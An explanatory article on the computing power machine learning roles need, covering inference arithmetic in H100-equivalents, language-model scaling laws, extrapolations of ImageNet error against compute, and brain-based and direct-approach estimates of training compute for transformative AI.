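# How much computing power machine learning needs for the roles people expect of it

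## What compute is and how a role's need for it is counted

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many people expect such programs to take on office work, research, driving and physical labour, in some cases for hundreds of millions of people. Each of these roles takes a very large amount of arithmetic. People in the field call this arithmetic, and the capacity to perform it, "compute". Chips, data centres and power stations take time to build, so a role could become possible well before there is enough hardware to fill it widely. Whether this is the case depends on figures, some of which are well known and others little better than guesses.

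### Operations, tokens and chips

The basic unit of computing work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The essay *Transformative AI and Compute* compares a number of operations to a distance. Ten million operations is a fixed amount of work, and the time it takes depends on the computer's speed, just as the time needed to travel a fixed distance depends on the vehicle's speed.

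The usual unit for comparing AI chips is Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. In *AI Chip Sales*, the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI converts every other chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed, in operations on 8-bit numbers, by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many such operations, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Both speeds have to be measured in the same number format, because halving the precision of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, as Epoch AI explains in *What you need to know about AI chips*. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of AI's near future, rates the H100 at about 2×10^15 8-bit operations per second, which would take a person doing one sum a second, without sleep, more than sixty million years.

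Most systems that people have in mind for desk jobs are language models. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and computes each token from its parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. Many recent models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for any given token. Each active parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition, so a model performs about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Relating each token to the text before it takes additional computation, which grows with the length of that text. OpenAI does not publish the size of its models, but Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, and so performs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token.

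No chip runs at its peak speed for long. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a chip achieves in real use, and for language models it is often low because of memory. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and at every step the chip must fetch the parameters from memory again while its arithmetic units sit idle. Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can use one fetch for all of them. Epoch AI fitted a model of this process to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, an openly available Chinese model. In that fit, the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed in the stages limited by arithmetic, and only 30% of their rated memory speed in the others. For OpenAI's chips, Epoch AI assumed an overall utilisation of 5% to 30%.

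The H100-equivalent is also an imperfect unit because it leaves out memory. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compared growth in 8-bit speed with growth in an index that also includes memory and the links between chips. The world's 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold, while its capacity to run agents (models that use tools and work through many steps on their own), as measured by the index, grew 4.6-fold. A count in H100-equivalents can therefore understate how much more work newer chips do.

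### Training a system and running it

A role needs compute first to train a system that can do the job, and then to run the trained system for everyone who uses it, which engineers call inference. Training is the process that sets the system's parameters. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, including any later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives a score.

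A model is trained once, however many people use it. The largest training run that Epoch AI has estimated, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. At peak speed, one H100 would need some 8,000 years for a run of that size, and 100,000 of them would need a month. The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. For a role that no system can yet fill, forecasters have to estimate training compute indirectly, for instance with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to compute, data and parameters. Using more compute to run a model cannot simply make up for missing ability. Epoch AI notes that people can do many tasks that current systems cannot, however much inference compute the systems use.

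The compute needed to run a system, by contrast, rises with every user. Some of Apple's software engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on AI, which Epoch AI estimates would buy about 5 million output tokens at the price of one leading model. Suppose a laboratory has a system that does a valuable job at that rate of use and needs 200 billion FLOP per token. Serving 1,000 members of staff means generating 5 billion tokens a day, which takes 10^21 FLOP. At 10% utilisation, the laboratory needs chips with a peak capacity of 10^22 FLOP a day, or about 58 H100-equivalents, which is a modest enough purchase to make the job clearly feasible.

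For a billion people using a system of the same ability, the same calculation gives 58 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Even if that stock grew 2.6-fold during 2026, all the AI chips in the world would not be enough for this one role.

The conclusion changes with the inputs. If each user needed 1 million written tokens a day, roughly what Epoch AI infers for the average Meta employee, a billion users would need about 12 million H100-equivalents, and the chips already sold would be enough. But the calculation leaves out the text that the system reads, and an agent usually reads far more than it writes. It also assumes that demand is spread evenly over 24 hours, and if all billion people worked the same eight hours, the requirement would triple.

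The two quantities are connected because the chips that train a system can also run it afterwards. The essay *Counting AGIs* opens with a passage in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expected that by about 2027 the resources used to train a model would be enough to run "millions of instances" of it. That would be enough for a very large research institute, but not for a billion people who each wanted an instance all day.

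### The running-compute identity

The laboratory example is a case of a general identity:

running compute = workers or users × tasks each × tokens per task × FLOP per token ÷ utilisation

If tasks are counted per day, the result is the number of operations the chips must be able to perform in a day at peak speed. Dividing it by an H100's daily maximum, about 1.7×10^20 operations, gives the number of H100-equivalents.

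The first factor is the number of people whose work the system does, or who use it. Headcounts are among the better-known inputs, but even for software engineers the estimates that Epoch AI cites run from 20 to 50 million worldwide, and the share of them who will use a system is a forecast. Tasks each is the number of tasks per person in the period. It depends on where one task ends and the next begins, so it is convenient to count in workday-equivalents, amounts of AI work that would take a person eight hours. FLOP per token can be calculated almost directly from the design of an open model, but for closed models such as GPT-5 it is uncertain by a factor of about six. Utilisation can be measured on test equipment, but companies seldom disclose what they achieve in their own data centres, and the 5% to 30% range for OpenAI also spans a factor of six.

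The remaining factor is tokens per task, which counts all the text the system reads and writes to finish one piece of work, including drafts and reasoning that the user never sees. The post *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* describes this factor as poorly measured, and a worked example supports that.

In October 2025 Epoch AI used the identity in reverse, to estimate the number of workers from the number of chips. Based on press reports, OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models. After allowing for utilisation, these could perform around 10^25 FLOP a day, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens. Figures on ChatGPT use gave an estimate of about 20 trillion, and the combined estimate was 19 trillion. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so at that rate OpenAI could deploy 80 million digital workers. But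 a model may not use the same number of tokens as a person would. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take people an hour, in a study by the evaluation group METR. At that rate a workday-equivalent takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and the same chips could support only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Much of that uncertainty comes from the number of tokens per workday, for which the highest figure above is more than thirty times the lowest. The METR figures seem the better guide for agents, because they are counts of the tokens a model actually used. But they cover only software tasks, and GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens for translation than human thinking time would suggest. Instead of counting tokens, some older estimates divide the available compute by the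 supposed speed of a human brain. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, OpenAI's chips would be equivalent to about 100,000 workers.

### The roles in question and the dispute over them

Five roles cover most of what people expect of machine learning: the office worker, the software engineer, the AI researcher, the driverless car and the general-purpose robot. The first three work through a computer, so the identity applies to them unchanged. A car or a robot handles a continuous stream of images and movements, so the identity must count hours of operation instead of tasks.

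As of December 2026, AI systems do much computer work at or near expert level but cannot yet fully replace most employees. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, a standard that leaves out physical work and most actual jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on the regular work of Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard for an employee. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent produced acceptable work on 15.8% of paid freelance projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test first came out.

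Partial success also adds to the compute a role needs, because failed attempts use tokens. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average score of 65% for the two leading models on Epoch's tasks. The rest has to be done by a person or by the same model on another try.

In May 2026, Epoch AI gave some support to the claim that the available compute must rise sharply before many of these roles become feasible. The number of tokens that the world's chips could produce, for a model of fixed size, was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number that people used was growing roughly tenfold. Epoch AI also reported that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, as one would expect in a shortage. The tenfold figure may overstate the growth in demand for compute. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models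 behind those tokens are, and ten times as many tokens from small models may take much less than ten times the compute.

One rival view holds that efficiency gains will meet the need. In the identity, FLOP per token and tokens per task fall and utilisation rises, so the same chips do more work. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes Luke Emberson and David Roodman's finding that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of office-type computer tasks, at roughly 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for an earlier model. If gains of that size continued, they would more than offset most hardware shortages. But cost and time are imperfect measures of compute, since cheaper or faster chips and lower profit margins can reduce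 them too. Users may also use the savings to run larger models and attempt harder tasks, in which case total demand would not fall.

The other rival view is that adoption limits how much compute is used, so the first two factors of the identity, users and tasks, stay small however many chips there are. In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults that Epoch AI published in August 2026, one in five said AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor. Price holds some users back, and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) observes that many tasks are already not worth the cost of the most expensive models. Supply may also soon exceed demand. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculated that the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run enough top-tier agents to match the working hours of 140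 to 700 million full-time employees. They are mainly uncertain whether demand will grow fast enough to use that capacity. Five months earlier, Epoch AI itself had thought a shortage likely.

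## Estimating training compute by extending measured performance curves

If no system can yet fill a role, forecasters have no finished model to measure, so they usually look at how performance has risen with training compute and assume that the curve will continue.

### The procedure and the cost of one training run

The estimate takes six steps.

1. Choose a measure of performance, for instance the share of photographs that a system labels wrongly.
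2. Collect results from many systems, with the training compute of each.
3. Fit a curve to the results. The usual choice is a power law, which looks like a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.
4. Set the level of performance that the role demands.
5. Extend the curve to that level and read off the compute.
6. Divide the compute by the speed that chips reach in practice, which gives chip-hours, and multiply by the price of a chip-hour.

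The arithmetic is easy. Most of the uncertainty comes from choosing the target, since nobody knows what score on which test would show that a system is a competent accountant, and from how far the curve must be extended past the last measured point to reach that target.

Developers seldom publish the number of operations in a training run, but a simple rule gives an estimate from the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from. Processing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, as it does when the model is in use. In training, the computer then compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual one, and works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change. For every layer, this backward pass involves two calculations, each about as large as the forward one. One shows how the error depends on the layer's parameters, so that the computer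 can adjust them. The other shows how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the computer needs before it can move on to the layer below. Together they add 4 FLOP, so that

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Researchers estimate training compute as 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Text the model trains on twice counts twice. The rule leaves out the extra computation that very long passages require.

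In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about 6 × 7×10^10 × 1.4×10^12, or 5.9×10^23 FLOP. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, half its 8-bit speed. At an assumed 40% utilisation, this run would take roughly 410,000 chip-hours, or 17 days on 1,000 chips. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, this run would cost about $1 million, not counting the experiments and failed attempts before it.

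### Two scaling laws for language models

The best-known curves of this kind come from language models. They show the model's loss, which is lower when the model assigns more probability to the token that comes next. A loss of 2 means the model typically assigned the right token a probability of about 14%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of one design, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and varied their size, data and training time. They fitted three formulas for the loss L:

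- L = (8.8×10^13 / N)^0.076, when data is plentiful;
- L = (5.4×10^13 / D)^0.095, when the model is large enough;
- L = (3.1×10^8 / C)^0.050, when the developer divides the compute C between model and data in the best way, with C in units of 8.64×10^19 FLOP.

Because the exponent in the last formula is small, modest reductions in error require large increases in compute. If error falls as compute to the power −a, then dividing the error by k takes k^(1/a) times the compute. With a = 0.050, cutting the loss by a tenth takes about 8 times the compute, and each further cut of a tenth multiplies the compute by about 8 again. A developer who started with a $1 million run would need a run of about $8 million for the first cut, $68 million for the second and $560 million for the third. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

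Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that most of any extra compute should go into larger models. Under their fit, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger and use almost twice as much data.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues found this advice wrong in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). During training, the adjustments to a model's parameters shrink on a schedule, and the model reaches its best loss only near the end of that schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule whatever the amount of data, so their shorter runs looked worse than they should have, and extra data looked less useful than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with schedules matched to the length of each run, and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla,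 which used roughly the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and about five times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad examination of knowledge, compared with Gopher's 60%.

Their fitted law is

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is a floor on the loss for models of any size, because text is never fully predictable. Kaplan's formulas have no floor, so extending them far enough gives impossibly low losses. The loss above the floor falls faster than it would under Kaplan's exponent, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute.

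A small change in the floor can also greatly change an estimate made by extending the curve a long way. With Chinchilla's compute, the formula gives a loss of 1.93 at best. Halving the distance to the floor, to 1.81, would take about 5×10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the estimate for Grok 4. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from one of the published graphs, fitted the same kind of formula again, and got a floor of about 1.82. With that floor, no amount of compute would bring the loss down to 1.81, even though the two fits give nearly the same loss for Chinchilla itself.

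### Projecting the cost of better image recognition

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, applied the procedure to the published results of whole fields instead of one family of models. They drew on 1,058 papers about image classification, object detection, question answering, translation and recognising names in text. Most of their usable data came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the annual ImageNet contest gave every group the same set of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, and the winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, the classification contest's last year. Those figures are top-5 errors, which count a system as wrong only if the correct label is not among its five best guesses. Thompson and colleagues used the stricter top-1 error,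 which allows one guess. The best system they found in 2020 got 11.5% of the images wrong.

They began with a statistical argument that compute must grow steeply. Deep networks tend to work best with more parameters than training examples, so a developer who adds examples has to add parameters in proportion. Training compute depends on parameters multiplied by examples, so it rises with the square of the number of examples. In statistical theory, the typical prediction error can shrink no faster than one over the square root of the number of examples. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times the examples and four times the parameters, or sixteen times the compute. If performance is defined as one divided by the error, compute has to grow at least as fast as the fourth power of performance.

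The argument fits language models less neatly. It assumes more parameters than data points, but Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute should still grow with the square of the parameter count, because Hoffmann and colleagues also found that parameters and data should grow in proportion.

In published results, compute rose much faster with performance than this minimum. On ImageNet, Thompson and colleagues found that compute had grown with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error took some 500 times the compute. In 2022 Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues issued a revision that included more papers and raised the power to about 12. They estimated that each halving took more than 5,000 times the compute, with a 95% interval from 1,500 to 17,500.

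| | Thompson and colleagues, 2020 | Thompson and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,058 | 1,527 |
| Compute in the main ImageNet fit | Operations in one pass through the network | Operations in the whole of training |
| Fitted power (95% interval) | 9 (7 to 13.9) | 12.1 (10.6 to 14.1) |
| Variation in results that compute explains | 43% | 71% |
| Fitted power when compute is chips × speed × time | About 14 | 10.8 |
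| Best top-1 error at the time | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| Projection for 5% error | 10^28 FLOP, $10^11 | 10^26 FLOP, $10^9 |
| Projection for 1% error | 10^37 FLOP, $10^20 | 10^33 FLOP, $10^16 |

The main fit of 2020 did not measure training compute, because it counted only the operations in a single pass through the network. That count reflects a model's size but not how long it trained. The revision makes an important change by also counting the passes. Few papers give enough detail for this. Of the 785 models that Thompson and colleagues catalogued, only 91 came with the number of operations. For ImageNet they had 80.

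The projected costs appear to rest on the other measure in the table, the number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time. Going from 11.5% error to 5% is a 2.3-fold improvement, and 2.3 to the power 14 is about 100,000, which matches the increase in the 2020 version. Going from 9% to 5% with an exponent of 10.8 takes about 570 times the compute, and the revision gives 567. The projected cost of reaching 5% error fell a hundredfold in two years, from $100 billion to $1 billion, even though the headline exponent rose. The fits for other tasks also changed. The exponent for object detection dropped from around 50 to 16, and the revision's exponent for recognizing names was 37, with an interval from 20 to 200, based on 12 models.

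Thompson and colleagues meant these projections to show how large the gains in efficiency would have to be, and did not expect anyone to pay such sums. The $10^16 for 1% error is roughly a hundred times the world economy's annual output. They concluded that deep learning could not reach the targets without efficiency gains on that scale.

### Whether published systems can stand in for an experiment

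The writer Gwern Branwen objected within days of the paper's first version, in the Alignment Forum discussion *preprint the computational limits of deep learning*. Several groups had by then run controlled experiments, scaling up a fixed design and measuring the result precisely. He complained that Thompson and colleagues had cited none of this work and had preferred "grabbing random datapoints from the overall literature". When another commenter pointed out that the paper did discuss such work, Branwen answered that only the 2022 revision did.

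The objection is serious. In an experiment like Kaplan's, the models share a design, so differences in compute can account for the differences in loss. Published ImageNet systems differ in design, training data and tuning quality as well as compute. Later systems tend to have both better methods and more compute, so it is hard to tell from a curve through all of them how much of the improvement came from each.

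In the revision, Thompson and colleagues defended their approach with two main arguments. The first was that an experiment covers only the methods the experimenters chose to try, whereas a survey of the field also captures everyone else's inventions. The second was that an experiment can make a method look better than it is. Researchers often take a leading model and shrink it. If the small versions perform very badly, the curve between small and large is steep, and the method seems to gain a lot from compute. In their extreme case, an imaginary model that becomes useless if it loses one operation would appear to scale superbly.

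Their real example is NASNet, a family of image models in which compute grew with only about the fifth power of performance. If that trend had continued, a NASNet with as much compute as one of the largest vision models would have had an error of 6.85%, more than two points better than the record. They took the absence of such a model as a sign that the trend does not hold, but it could also mean that nobody had trained one. Their comparison with EfficientNet is more persuasive. That family stayed close to the best results at most levels of compute, and its exponent, 12.3, was almost the same as the 12.2 they found for the whole field on the same measure.

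They also tried to separate better methods from greater compute by adding the year of publication to the fit. Three years of better methods had about the same effect as ten times the compute, and the exponent for compute rose to 15.5. This answers part of Branwen's complaint, since extra compute seems to improve performance even less among systems of similar age, but it doesn't account for differences in training data or tuning. A controlled curve such as Hoffmann's is a better guide to the compute needed for a larger version of a known method. The survey is more useful as a history of how much compute each improvement in a field took, and its exponents have changed too much between versions to be used for estimating a compute budget.

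### What happened on ImageNet afterwards

In 2021 Thompson's group wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* that recent gains might suggest an ImageNet error of 5% by 2025 (quoted in Mind Matters, 2021). They estimated that training such a system would emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month.

Accuracy has not come close to that. The best system in the 2022 revision had an error of 9.0%. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (February 2023) introduced Lion, a training method that cut the compute for one kind of preliminary training to as little as a fifth but improved on the best ImageNet result by only 0.1 point. Later that year, Srivastava and Sharma (2023) reported an error of 7.6% (92.4% accuracy) in *OmniVec*. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (August 2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues tested ten models, the best of which had an error of 8.7% on the original labels.

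This looks like the stagnation that Thompson and colleagues warned of, but a shortage of compute does not explain it well. The revised estimate for reaching 5% error was about 10^26 FLOP, and training Grok 4 took about five times that. At the H100 speed and price assumed above for Chinchilla, 10^26 FLOP costs around $170 million, not $1 billion. At least one company has therefore had enough compute, and used it to train a language model.

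The OmniVec result also suggests that more compute was not the only way to reduce error. By the revised curve, cutting error from 9.0% to 7.6% should take about six times the compute. When Srivastava and Sharma enlarged a standard image model to the size of their own network, its accuracy rose from 88.5% to 89.1%. Their network, which also learned from video, sound, text and depth images, reached 92.4%. They list the computation added by the extra data as a limitation, but most of the gain came from the method and the data, which a curve of error against compute cannot predict.

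### How the estimates go wrong

Faults in the test better explain the stalled scores. Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect, including those of the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the images show objects from several categories, but the original test accepts only one. A system that named every object correctly would be marked wrong on at least 12% of the images. To reach an error of 5%, let alone 1%, a system has to reproduce many of the annotators' mistakes.

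The leading image models apparently already reproduce errors in the benchmark's labels. EVA-02, the most accurate model in the comparison, gained almost nothing when Volkov and colleagues corrected the labels, while GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI, gained 5 points. On the corrected labels, about two thirds of EVA-02's remaining errors fall on images whose original label was wrong. The power law that Thompson and colleagues fitted has no error floor to account for wrong labels, so it gives compute estimates even for score improvements that no longer reflect better image recognition.

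Harder tests do not necessarily solve the problem. ImageNet-Hard, for example, consists of images on which earlier models were marked wrong, often because the label itself was wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used judges to estimate that between 37% and 58% of its labels are mistaken. A forecaster who moves from a saturated benchmark to a harder one should check a sample of the answers before fitting a curve to the scores.

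Even with perfect labels, the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve when the target lies far from the data. Thompson and colleagues found that an exponential curve fitted about as well as a power law. The choice hardly matters within the range of the data, but at 5% error the power law gives 10^26 FLOP and the exponential 10^30, and at 1% they give 10^33 and 10^92. A confidence interval for the exponent does not include this uncertainty, because it is calculated for a single assumed shape. It would be more honest to report both results, and to stop extending the curves where they differ by more than a factor of about ten.

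Reinforcement learning is a more recent source of error. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's curves describe only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and people often apply the 6ND rule to that stage alone. Suppose a model of Chinchilla's size then goes through reinforcement learning, making 100 million attempts at various tasks and writing 10,000 tokens in each, or a trillion in all. Writing the tokens takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and learning from them takes up to 6 more. The total is up to 5.6×10^23 FLOP, which would nearly double the training compute. This stage may greatly improve the model's work while hardly changing its loss on ordinary text, in which case the forecaster misses both the added compute and the improvement. A curve of training compute also leaves out what a model gains from using more compute when it answers.

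For the roles considered here, the weakest step in this method is inferring from a benchmark score whether a system can do a job. In 2015 the winning system in the ImageNet contest had a top-5 error rate of 3.57%, against roughly 5% for a trained person, but this did not make it able to do the jobs of people who look at images for a living. Scores can even rank systems in the wrong order. In tests by Volkov and colleagues, EVA-02 scored 91.3% on the original ImageNet labels and GPT-5.4 only 72.5%, yet of the two only GPT-5.4 can draft a letter or write a program. A curve fitted to ImageNet scores would place GPT-5.4 below EVA-02 and would not show how much compute office work needs.

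Loss on text is a broader measure, but nobody has established what loss would match the performance of a competent office worker or researcher. A forecaster can extend Hoffmann's curve to any value above the floor and still not know whether the resulting model could do such a job. For roles that no test covers, some forecasters use other reference points, such as the amount of computation in a human brain.

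## Estimating training compute when no benchmark captures the job

No test score corresponds to being "able to do most human work", so forecasters have no benchmark trend to extrapolate. They have mostly relied on one of two substitutes. One is the human brain, which can do the work and whose computation researchers can roughly estimate. The other is a model whose writing nobody can tell from an expert's. Such a model presumably has the abilities the expert needed to write the text, and forecasters can use scaling laws to estimate how much compute it would take to train.

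### How fast the brain computes

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. He wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts, and he considered four methods of estimating the answer.

The mechanistic method counts the signals in a brain. A brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal each other, and an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. Multiplying the two gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

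The functional method starts with the compute machines need to approximate the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales that up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gave this method less weight, since the retina differs from the rest of the brain and nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does.

The limit method gives an upper bound on the brain's computing power. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3×10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7×10^21 bits a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can do at most about 7×10^21 FLOP/s.

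The communication method, which Carlsmith only sketched, compares communication between neurons with communication inside computers. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* uses a comparison of this kind and estimates that the brain's performance was between one and thirty times that of the best supercomputer of the time.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and put the chance that it needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. A single H100 runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, but he warned against reading too much into such comparisons. The computer also needs enough memory, fast enough links and, above all, the right software, which may be very hard to create. In machine learning, training produces that software. One image classifier he cites took about 10^19 FLOP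 to train and takes only 10^10 FLOP to label a picture.

### Cotra's six biological anchors

In her draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his brain estimate to work out how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI). By this she meant a model that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much computation it took to "train" a human brain. The question has no single answer, so she gave six and weighted each by how much she believed it. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises them.

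| Anchor | What it assumes training must match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A brain-speed network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network with feedback after hours or days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
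| Neural network, long horizon | The same network with feedback after weeks to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP/s the lifetime anchor would be 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's summary starts from 10^27, which presumably already includes a large allowance for inefficiency. Cotra then raised it further, to 10^28, reasoning that machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts and that a low figure would have made AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, a serious candidate for transformative AI.

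For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm. A total of 10^41 FLOP, spread over the 600 million years or more that neurons have existed, is a few thousand operations per second for each animal.

The three neural-network anchors begin with a model that performs about as many operations as a brain for each second's worth of material, which for text is three or four words. Existing networks show how many parameters a model of that speed tends to have, and scaling laws then give the number of training examples. The largest uncertainty is the length of one example, which Cotra called the effective horizon: roughly, how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped or hurt. So

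training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to run a company might wait months. Cotra's short horizon for this feedback ranges from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium one up to 12 days, and the long one up to 32 years. The genome anchor uses far fewer parameters but a long horizon, because a gene's effect on survival and reproduction takes a lifetime to measure.

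To get dates, Cotra estimated when a developer could afford each compute budget. She assumed that the cost of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, that the compute needed for a fixed result would halve every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. Her combined forecast gave a 10% chance that the compute would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* points out that the probability for 2036 varied widely with her assumptions, from 2% in her conservative version to 45% in her aggressive one, with a best guess of 18%.

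In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI about a decade earlier, to around 2040. She put the probability at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, had come to think that training with short horizons might suffice, and had seen AI improve faster than she expected.

Also in 2022, Epoch AI projected when the largest training run would pass each anchor. It assumed that training compute would keep doubling every six months, as it was at the time, until some uncertain date, and then slow to the older pace of doubling about every 20 months. It did not account for algorithmic progress. The largest run was projected to pass the lowest anchor in August 2030, the median of the six in August 2046 and the highest in May 2072. The intervals are wide, spanning 2039 to 2060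 for the median anchor.

### The direct approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, estimate training compute without reference to the brain. They reason that a model nobody can tell from a competent person must be competent, since any failing would reveal the difference. But a competent model can still be distinguishable from a person, as when a program plays Go superbly in an obviously inhuman style. Their method therefore gives something like an upper bound on the compute a task needs.

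The method gives a meaning to the loss in a scaling law. The part of the loss above the floor measures how far the model's predictions differ from real writing. A perfect statistician who reads a text of unknown origin gains, on average, exactly that much evidence per token about whether a person or the model wrote it. People notice less, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply by a slowdown factor:

tokens a judge needs = slowdown × evidence required ÷ loss above the floor

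To be 90% confident, a judge needs about 1.76 of evidence, measured in the units of the loss. With Chinchilla's compute, Hoffmann's law gives a loss 0.24 above the floor, so a perfect judge would need about 7 tokens to recognise the model. A person 50 times slower would need about 370 tokens, or a few paragraphs.

Suppose the model must write a scientific paper, which Epoch AI estimates is 5,600 tokens long. To get past the same judge for that length, the model's loss must be within 0.016 of the lowest possible loss, about a fifteenth of Chinchilla's distance from it. Each halving of that distance takes about 90 times the compute, so training would take roughly 3×10^31 FLOP.

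The result is extremely sensitive to the inputs. Nobody had reliable data on the slowdown, so Epoch AI polled its own staff, whose answers had a median of 53 and a middle range of 10 to 290. At a slowdown of 290, the paper-length target takes about 3×10^26 FLOP, less than Grok 4 used. At 10, it takes 10^36 FLOP. The scaling law also matters, since the version of Hoffmann's law refitted by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues lowers the middle figure to about 2×10^29 FLOP.

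In *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, Barnett gave a central range of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 methods and a hard upper bound of about 10^40. He also thought the approach would most likely prove useless for forecasting. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines the same method with trends in spending, chips and algorithms. It gives a 57% chance that the compute will be available by 2030, with a median of 2029. This date is early partly because Epoch AI scaled the requirement down towards 10^25 FLOP, by a factor of its own choosing, to account for the method yielding an upper bound.

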